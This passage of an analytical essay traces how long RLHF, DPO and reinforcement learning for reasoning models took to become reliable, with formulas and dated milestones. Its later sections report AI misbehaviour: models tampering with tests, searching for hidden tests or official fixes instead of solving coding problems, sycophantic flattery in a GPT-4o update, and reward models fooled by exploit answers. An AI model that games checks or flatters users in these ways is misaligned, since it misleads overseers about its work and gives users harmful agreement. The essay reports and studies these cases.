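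| Dependable default | About February 2020, after 2 years 8 months | Not yet, after 9 years 6 months |
| Explanation | Partial since February 2020 | Partial since February 2023 |

The first reproduction happened no later than 2018, when a separate team published a translation paper that Xiong and colleagues cite for its record results with the original design. OPT-175B counts as a reproduction of GPT-3 because it roughly matched GPT-3 on most of the language tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested. The 2020 date for a dependable default is less certain because Xiong and colleagues showed that pre-norm removed the most delicate hyperparameters on three tasks, but did not measure how often training fails across many seeds.

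The largest runs are marked "not yet" partly because of how the column is defined. Engineers move on to a bigger model once they can train the current one, so the largest run is always at a size that few people have tried. Training at a given size has probably become much more reliable. The biggest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as Meta planned for OPT-175B, so its 40 rollbacks are spread over far more training.

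The finished models also work well, because engineers can detect a spike in the loss and return to a saved copy. The K2-Horizon team's monitor checks the loss every 30 minutes. An alignment technique may give no such signal when it stops working on a larger model.

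## How long did reinforcement learning from human feedback take?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between its outputs. It has been used longer than any other alignment technique, so its history is probably the best guide to how long a new one will take to become reliable. Outside teams could run the training reliably about six and a half years after its invention, but after nine and a half years the trained models still don't behave reliably.

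### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with a language model that already writes fluently, and developers often train it first on good answers that people wrote. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. People choose between answers more consistently than they score them out of ten.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). When a person has preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss is

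loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the other one 1, it predicts the person's choice with a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

The language model then trains to get high scores, typically with PPO, the reinforcement learning method with clipped updates. The reward for an answer is

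R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With β = 0.05, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is called the KL divergence, and it is the usual measure of how far a model has drifted.

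The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer. Its scores for very different text are little better than guesses, and some will be much too high.

### Backflips and copied sentences

The basic idea is older, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues first made it work with deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. After 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward for backflips.

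Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback. Christiano and colleagues report that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable than training on the true reward. They ran each experiment with real people only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often the method failed.

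One failure, like DQN's problems, arose because the agent's data changes as it learns. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model had no data on the agent's later behaviour. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies continued indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely prevented this.

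Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The method worked well on simple matters of style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote "positive and happy" story continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

Summaries were harder. After the model was trained on 60,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but it had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. A program that just copied the first three sentences did slightly better than the model.

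Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The researchers agreed with each other about the best of four summaries 61% of the time, but agreed with the labelers far less often (guessing would give 25%). Training succeeded at maximising the labelers' approval, which didn't match what the researchers wanted.

### The sign error

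In a well-known accident during the 2019 project, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the model towards the text that people would rate worst. Flipping the reward alone would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing natural English.

Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when the run had finished.

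This was an extreme case of a silent bug. The labelers could have seen at once that something was wrong, but they had no way to intervene. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers a way to stop the training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

### From summaries to assistants

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed the copying problem, mainly by managing the labelers better. The researchers gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. They also collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to check. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

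The models were larger too, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the published data included 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference by only about 5 percentage points.

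The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took about 320 days of processor time, and the labelers worked for thousands of hours.

In March 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the result, InstructGPT. Labelers compared answers to prompts that people had submitted to earlier versions of the model. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method.

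OpenAI took four years and nine months to get from the first paper to a general assistant, and several of the same people worked on it throughout.

### What outsiders had to discover

The first open reproduction of the 2020 summarisation results appeared three and a half years later, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose summaries because general assistants are harder to evaluate. The paper lists 25 details of the data, models and training, many of which are easy to get wrong.

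One detail concerns the token that marks the end of a text, which many programmers also use to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the real end marker, and the model never learns to stop writing. Huang and colleagues used a separate token for the filler. They also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without an end marker, because the reward model's score is valid only at that marker.

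Huang and colleagues also disabled dropout, which randomly switches off units. Dropout makes an answer's probability vary even when the model hasn't changed, which distorts PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities.

The 2020 paper's formula for the reward model's starting weights contained an error, which Huang and colleagues found by reading OpenAI's code. The paper also didn't explain how OpenAI had trained on a million examples with only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues made an educated guess that OpenAI had reused posts.

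With these details in place, the recipe was fairly simple. It used one learning rate for all three training stages and needed no search over settings. Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with four random seeds for each size, and used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. GPT-3.5 rated summaries from the best model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, as better nearly 80% of the time.

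Two of the four smallest models, however, drifted far from the starting model and ran their words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over human ones less than 20% of the time. But both runs received higher rewards than the others, so a team that looked only at the reward would have picked them as its best.

The reproduction was not fully independent, since OpenAI had released its data, some code and a trained model. Other companies had used RLHF earlier. Anthropic, for example, trained an assistant with it in 2022, but its team included people who had worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers, so its work doesn't show that outsiders could use the method.

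The work was also less difficult than the three and a half years suggest. It needed a lot of computing power and a family of open models in several sizes, and the family that Huang and colleagues used came out only in 2023. Probably few outside teams were trying before ChatGPT made the method famous.

### Direct preference optimization

By the time of the reproduction, many teams had stopped using the most fragile part of the method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) used a short piece of algebra to show how to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning.

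For any reward r, there is a formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up every possible answer, so nobody can use the formula directly. But it can be solved for the reward:

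r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss for the language model itself:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)))

At the start of training, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the other answer half as likely. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

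PPO usually needs three or four networks in memory, and the model must keep writing new answers during training. DPO needs the model, a frozen copy of the starting model and a fixed set of comparisons, which makes it similar to ordinary classification. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and simple dialogue with little tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also says that DPO has more stable training and much simpler code.

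Outside teams adopted DPO quickly. Huang and colleagues mention two 2023 models trained with it, Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, and a version of Tulu with 70 billion. But in their tests, DPO was worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which of two new summaries people preferred, for every model size and seed.

Ziegler and colleagues already had the formula for the best policy in their 2019 paper, where they used it to check how close PPO had come to the best possible result. DPO, which builds on the same formula, came three years and eight months later, although it needed no new hardware or data.

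### When higher scores mean worse answers

DPO made training easier, but it didn't solve over-optimisation, in which a model's score rises while the quality of its output falls. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this in 2020. When they optimised a model heavily for high scores, people's opinion of its summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

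*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Human judgments cost too much for this, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score highly on the smaller models.

They also tried a simpler way of optimising, called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The true quality followed these curves:

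best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the strength of the drift penalty). For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. As an example, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True quality |
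|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Using a reward model to choose the best of 22,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing the best of 6, although the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found this best-of-n curve with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for 60,000.

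In one example with real answers, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher, but its true score was −0.34. Single questions are noisy, and the true score recovered with more answers, but the average over many questions follows the curve.

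Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The drift penalty helped less than expected and worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, and that the same formula fits them as fits reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

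More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. When the data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so the improvement grows by about 41%. The formula also gives developers a rule for how much drift to allow, which is to raise K in step with log M. Aouad and colleagues tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted very well.

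Both studies used a model in place of people, so they leave out the further problem that people may approve of the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues cite an example from the 2017 work, in which a robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Flattery and cheating in recent models

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began removing it three days after release. OpenAI wrote in early May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

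The training had run normally, the update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery. The public found the problem before OpenAI did, although the company had by then worked on the method for eight years.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it persists. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal relationships. They found that AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

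The cause of this flattery is disputed. The most obvious explanation is the preference data, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues against this explanation. It measures flattery at different stages of training, for example by checking how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For a developer who relies on RLHF, the cause matters less than the fact that RLHF hasn't removed the flattery.

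Reward models also remain easy to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, they scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. On one type of exploit, one model did so only 21% of the time, far worse than guessing. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit.

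Language models also sometimes exploit automatic scores, for instance by tampering with the tests that check their code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates of exploitation from 0% for two Claude models from late 2025 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's rate in one setting does not predict its rate in another, so the zeros, though encouraging, may not hold elsewhere.

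Results were worse on harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), nearly every model tried to find the answers to difficult programming problems instead of working them out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some searched the disk for hidden tests. The study did not include OpenAI's models. *Coding or Cheating?* attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning on coding tasks that leaked their answers. Human feedback therefore probably didn't cause it, but any that these models had received didn't prevent it either.

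### Dating the milestones

Because reliable training doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour, the two need separate dates.

| Milestone | Training | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | June 2017 | June 2017 |
| Working demonstration | June 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games | September 2020, on summaries |
| Independent reproduction | By March 2024 at the latest | By March 2024 at the latest, on summaries |
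| Dependable default | About the end of 2023, with DPO, after 6 years 6 months | Not yet, after 9 years 6 months |
| Explanation | Partial | Partial since October 2022 |

The behaviour column leaves out the 2019 summaries because the labelers' approval of them depended on copying. The date for a dependable default in training is based on how quickly other teams adopted DPO, since nobody seems to have measured DPO's failure rate over many seeds and tasks. That date is earlier than the reproduction because DPO avoided the stage that was hardest to reproduce. If only the original method with PPO counts, the date would be later or there would be none, since 2 of the 12 models that Huang and colleagues trained that way were useless.

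RLHF clearly makes models more useful, and hundreds of millions of people rely on the result. By a strict standard, though, it is not yet reliable, because developers still can't depend on how a finished model will behave, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Gao's curves only partly explain this, because they describe how quality falls but don't predict which bad behaviour will appear.

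Some of the delay was avoidable, as the gap between the 2019 formula and DPO suggests. But some steps depended on the results of earlier ones. The researchers had to train a model on the labels before they could see that labelers were rewarding copied sentences. Fixing this took a year and required new instructions, new comparisons and another round of training.

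## Did reinforcement learning for reasoning models settle faster?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The reinforcement learning behind such models became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. Money, computers and interested researchers were plentiful by then, so this history is a good test of whether new methods now become reliable sooner. An outside team published a stable recipe for mathematics problems twenty months after the main algorithm appeared. But in November 2026, researchers were still studying why training collapses when models learn to use tools.

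### Training on checkable answers

RLHF needs a reward model because no program can check whether an essay is good. But many mathematics problems have a known final answer, and a computer can test code by running it. The reward can then be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model being trained has no reward model to exploit, though it may still find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

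Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in February 2024 as a cheaper version of PPO. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO drops this network. The model answers each question several times, and the advantage of each answer is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

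where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The rest is PPO's clipped objective with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

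| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training with GRPO on 64 answers per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This first version still took its rewards from a learned reward model. DeepSeek also used GRPO for two larger general models, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so it had relied on the method for some time before R1 made it famous.

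### Faults in the loss

In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Zichen Liu and others, described two biases in the formula, one related to answer length and the other to question difficulty. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. This does little to discourage long, wrong answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which doubles the update for a question the model gets right half the time but triples it for one it gets right once in eight attempts. Liu's version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

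DAPO, from another team, appeared the same month. It raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28, so an unlikely token can gain a little more probability in each round, which helps keep the model's answers varied. DAPO also deals with the case in the last row of the table, where all eight answers are right. Every advantage is then 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, so DAPO keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch in which each question has both right and wrong answers.

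A third change, GSPO, followed in July. GRPO rewards whole answers but calculates PPO's ratio of new to old probability for each token. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer, mainly to help train mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small update can send a token to different experts and abruptly change its probability.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) later compared these ideas in one system. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. GSPO and another alternative, CISPO, both clearly beat DAPO's loss. So researchers had fixed several real faults within eighteen months of GRPO's introduction, but some of these faults had little effect on the results, and the worst one was outside the formula.

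### Two programs for one model

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually involves two programs. An inference engine generates the answers because it produces text quickly. A training program then recalculates the probability of every token and computes the gradient. Both programs use the same parameters, so they should assign each token exactly the same probability.

An inference engine and a training program get different results from the same model because they add numbers in different orders, and the order affects how computers round the sums. The inference engine processes tokens one at a time, while the training program processes them together. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a very coarse 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2.

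The differences are usually tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who described the problem on 5 August, found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. Small differences also build up. If every token's probability were 0.1% too high, the probability of a 1,000-token answer would be 2.7 times too high, though in practice some of the errors cancel.

Marek and Ryabinin explain why this can ruin a run. For each token, let s be the gradient of the log of its probability, and let R be the reward. The average update is then

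average of R × s = (average R × average s) + covariance of R and s

The covariance is the useful part, because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, drift, is zero if the two programs agree, but otherwise it pulls the training program's probabilities towards the inference engine's. As with DQN, the target moves whenever the network does, because the system copies the new parameters back to the inference engine. The engine makes the same kind of rounding errors as before, so the next update pulls in the same direction.

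Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, ran into the problem in September 2025, when four runs training a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools collapsed. None of the standard fixes worked. Even the simplest version of the algorithm failed, so they suspected the underlying software.

The best evidence that the mismatch causes collapse comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026), which describes an inference engine whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. The paper compares two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in their inference engine. The run with an ordinary engine began to fail after step 280, and its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the run with the matching engine kept improving and reached 0.753. Similar tests on a smaller model gave the same result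 with three random seeds.

### Rival cures

Yao and colleagues' remedy was to multiply each token's update by the ratio of its two probabilities, capped so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. Liu and colleagues preferred to use the ratio for the whole answer and discard answers where it was too high.

In October 2025, Qi, Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler fix in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, which was to switch to FP16, an older 16-bit number format. Most large models train in BF16, the 16-bit format whose rounding had caused trouble for the engineers of InfiX-V1. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16's steps are eight times finer. However, FP16 has a smaller range, with a maximum of about 65,500, which could cause problems in very large models.

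They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. The table gives the best training accuracy in one of the two software frameworks they used.

| Method | Number format | Best accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% | Yes |
| GRPO with capped token ratios | BF16 | 82% | Yes |
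| GRPO that discards mismatched answers | BF16 | 95% | No |
| Basic policy gradient with a whole-answer ratio | FP16 | 99% | No |

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Much of the work on better losses may therefore have been treating a symptom of rounding.

Later tests were less favourable to FP16. *Relax* (2026) reports that FP16 cut the mismatch by a factor of 7.7 in a 4-billion-parameter model and sped up early learning, but left final rewards about the same as with BF16. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that changing the format did not prevent collapse in their experiment.

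Zhang and colleagues blame the training process as well as rounding errors. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value, the mismatch stayed small, even though they kept the same number format. They suspect that training moves the parameters into regions where rounding errors have larger effects.

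They also noticed a warning sign around step 100, when the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the error in the gradient grows at most with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length can raise this limit ninefold. Their fix, which they first described in December 2025 and published as a paper in February 2026, bases the learning rate schedule on when this growth occurs. If it occurs at step 100, the schedule halves the learning rate every 180 steps until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This worked for two models, but they found the multiplier of 1.8 by trial and error.

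The two studies also contradict each other on the older remedies. In Qi's tests, capping the token ratios failed and discarding mismatched answers worked, but in Zhang's, capping was the only correction of this kind that prevented collapse. A newcomer who followed either paper could have chosen the wrong remedy, just as TRPO users in 2017 could have chosen the wrong implementation.

The May 2026 study found that combining a cap on token ratios with discarding badly mismatched answers came close to matching the exact engine's results. Marek and Ryabinin's method subtracts the drift directly. By September 2026, they had trouble finding realistic mismatches severe enough to distinguish the best methods in short tests, which suggests that several methods now work well in ordinary conditions.

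### ScaleRL

ScaleRL, a recipe that Khatri and colleagues published in October 2025, is the strongest candidate for a dependable default. Their study took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. The recipe consists entirely of existing components, such as the CISPO loss and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer.

To compare recipes, they fitted a curve to the share of new problems that a model solves after C hours of training:

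R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, M is the time it takes to make half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. With illustrative values of R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.61, M = 2,000 and B = 2, the model solves 43% of the problems after 2,000 hours, 59% after 8,000 and 60% after 16,000.

The curve shows separately how quickly a recipe learns and the ceiling its performance approaches. Some methods looked best in short runs but had a lower ceiling. Using higher numerical precision in the last layer raised the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61. But when Khatri and colleagues undid any one of their choices in the finished recipe, the ceiling barely changed. Outsiders who make a small mistake in following the recipe will therefore probably still reach a similar ceiling.

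They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 processor-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had spent on R1-Zero, an early version of R1, though on newer processors. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed the forecast closely. The curve is nearly flat by the halfway point, which makes the second half fairly easy to predict, so the run is better evidence that training was stable than that the formula is right. It lasted 7,400 steps without collapsing, whereas Zhang's run failed at about 300. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its forecast.

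Three separate runs of ScaleRL had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. This is encouraging, but three runs can't rule out occasional failures. The experiments covered mathematics and some programming, and Khatri and colleagues left tool use for later work.

### Collapses in tool use and self-training

GRPO often collapses when training models that use tools, such as a model that searches the web, reads the results and searches again before it answers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions with a search engine in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. Between steps 60 and 120, the reward kept rising while the model gave its own correct answers less and less probability. After step 120, that probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run failed.

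Deng and colleagues trace this to the shared advantage. When an answer is wrong, GRPO penalises every token in it, including a correct first search. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a correct search, so the model was learning to avoid correct searches. Their fix penalises the model when an action in a good answer becomes less likely, and it improved average results by 37% to 45% over plain GRPO. They also report that PPO, the older method, is more stable in this setting.

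Other researchers give different causes. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that models start writing malformed tool commands although they can still do the underlying task, and that training on good examples first helps prevent this. *RTPO* (2026) gives the mismatch between the two programs as the cause. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) again examined when GRPO penalises tool use, eleven months after Deng's paper. These causes may all be real, but a user can't yet tell in advance which one will matter.

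Repeated self-training has a similar problem. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a basic policy gradient. In one run, the model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin found the same rise and fall across several seeds in chains of ten short training rounds. GRPO raised the average final score from 11.8% to 20.7%, but the model lost about 17 percentage points between its peak and the end of each round. Stopping early and keeping the best copy helped the basic method, as it had with BigGAN. But when Lin combined early stopping with GRPO, one of three chains collapsed in the last round.

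GRPO normally needs fresh answers after every few updates, but Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, reused each batch of answers for 1,024 updates. Training collapsed at first, but became stable once they ignored any low-scoring answer containing a token the model had since become extremely unlikely to produce. With this change, training took on average about a third less time than standard GRPO.

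### Dating the milestones

| Milestone | Date | Time since introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | February 2024, with GRPO | – |
| Working demonstration | February 2024, on mathematics problems | None |
| Independent reproduction | By March 2025, if DAPO counts | 1 year 1 month |
| Dependable default, mathematics | October 2025, with ScaleRL | 1 year 8 months |
| Dependable default, tool use | Not yet | More than 2 years 9 months |
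| Explanation | Partial since August 2025 | 1 year 6 months for the partial account |

The reproduction date is lenient because the DAPO team changed the algorithm instead of repeating DeepSeek's experiment. The waits for the last two defaults are counted from the same starting point, but few people are likely to have tried GRPO with tools in 2024, so the figure for tool use somewhat overstates the wait.

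Twenty months is a reasonable estimate for mathematics problems, but it is the most favourable one. Nobody seems to have run ScaleRL a hundred times, and in June 2026 *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues) still said that this kind of training "remains fragile". The estimate also covers only whether training succeeds. ScaleRL's curves measure how many problems a model solves, not whether it has learned to cheat on other tasks.

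The measured delay depends even more on the choice of starting date. Counting from R1 instead would give nine months, and counting from PPO would give more than eight years. GRPO uses PPO's clipping and RLHF's drift penalty, and it trains transformers, which other people had already made reliable. It is more a revision of an old method than a new one, so its short delay is weak evidence of how long a new idea would take.

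The clearest sign of faster progress is how quickly fixes spread. Yao and colleagues' page lists five software packages that had adopted their correction within 17 days of the page's first appearance. By contrast, researchers took almost three years to show how much PPO depended on undocumented details in its code. However, no one diagnosed the mismatch that Yao and colleagues corrected until a year and a half after GRPO appeared, and seven months after R1 made the method famous.

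The evidence that delays are shrinking is weak. Twenty months is much shorter than the six and a half years for RLHF training, but batch normalization took only about a year in 2015, with far fewer people and computers. Batch normalization was easier to get working, so the difficulty of the problem may matter more than when people work on it.

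## What do the six histories show when put together?

The six methods took a median of about five and a half years to get from a first paper to a recipe that outsiders could rely on. A looser definition of "reliable" gives about four years, and a stricter one gives more than ten. All three figures are probably too low, because the six methods are famous and the sample leaves out methods that researchers gave up on.

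### The dates side by side

The table shows how long each method took after its first paper to reach the other milestones. Where more than one date is defensible, it gives the earliest and the latest. A plus sign means the method had not reached the milestone as of December 2026.

| Method | First paper | Working demonstration | Independent reproduction | Dependable default | Partial explanation |
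|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning | December 2013 | At once | 1 yr 7 mo to 3 yr 11 mo | 9 yr 1 mo to 13 yr+ | Undated |
| GANs | June 2014 | At once to 1 yr 5 mo | 1 yr 5 mo | 5 yr 6 mo to 12 yr 6 mo+ | 3 yr 7 mo |
| Batch normalization | February 2015 | At once | 10 mo | 1 yr to 3 yr 1 mo | 3 yr 3 mo |
| Transformers | June 2017 | At once to about 3 yr | 1 yr 6 mo to 4 yr 11 mo | 2 yr 8 mo to 9 yr 6 mo+ | 2 yr 8 mo to 5 yr 8 mo |
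| RLHF | June 2017 | At once to 3 yr 3 mo | 6 yr 9 mo | 6 yr 6 mo to 9 yr 6 mo+ | 5 yr 4 mo |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | February 2024 | At once | 1 yr 1 mo | 1 yr 8 mo to 2 yr 10 mo+ | 1 yr 6 mo |

The later dates for transformers refer to the largest models of each period. The wait for RLHF is unfinished because the models it trains do not yet behave reliably.

The reproduction dates for deep reinforcement learning come from two papers on DQN, the Atari-playing network. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) tested DQN and then added a memory to it, which suggests that another team could make it work by July 2015. Extending DQN is weaker evidence than repeating its main result on Atari, which *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) did more than two years later. It stresses details such as when to treat a game as finished and which version of gradient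 descent to use.

Most of the first papers already contained a valuable result, so almost all of the delay came afterwards. An impressive first paper is therefore weak evidence of how soon other people can use the method.

For GANs and reasoning models, a partial explanation came before the earliest date for a dependable default, and for transformers the two came in the same month. This suggests that understanding a failure helps people fix it. But batch normalization became dependable more than two years before anyone could explain well why it worked, so an explanation isn't always necessary.

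### Estimating a median with unfinished cases

Some of the waits in the table are censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. Leaving these out would make the typical wait look too short, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting the time so far as the full wait would have the same effect.

Deep reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a method that is not yet reliable. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which describes training PPO to park a vehicle, adds to the evidence from the failed PPO runs that Tanaka and Mahmood counted. Settings that worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking failed for parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, larger batches and longer training. Omi and colleagues also found that the best offline algorithm varied substantially between environments.

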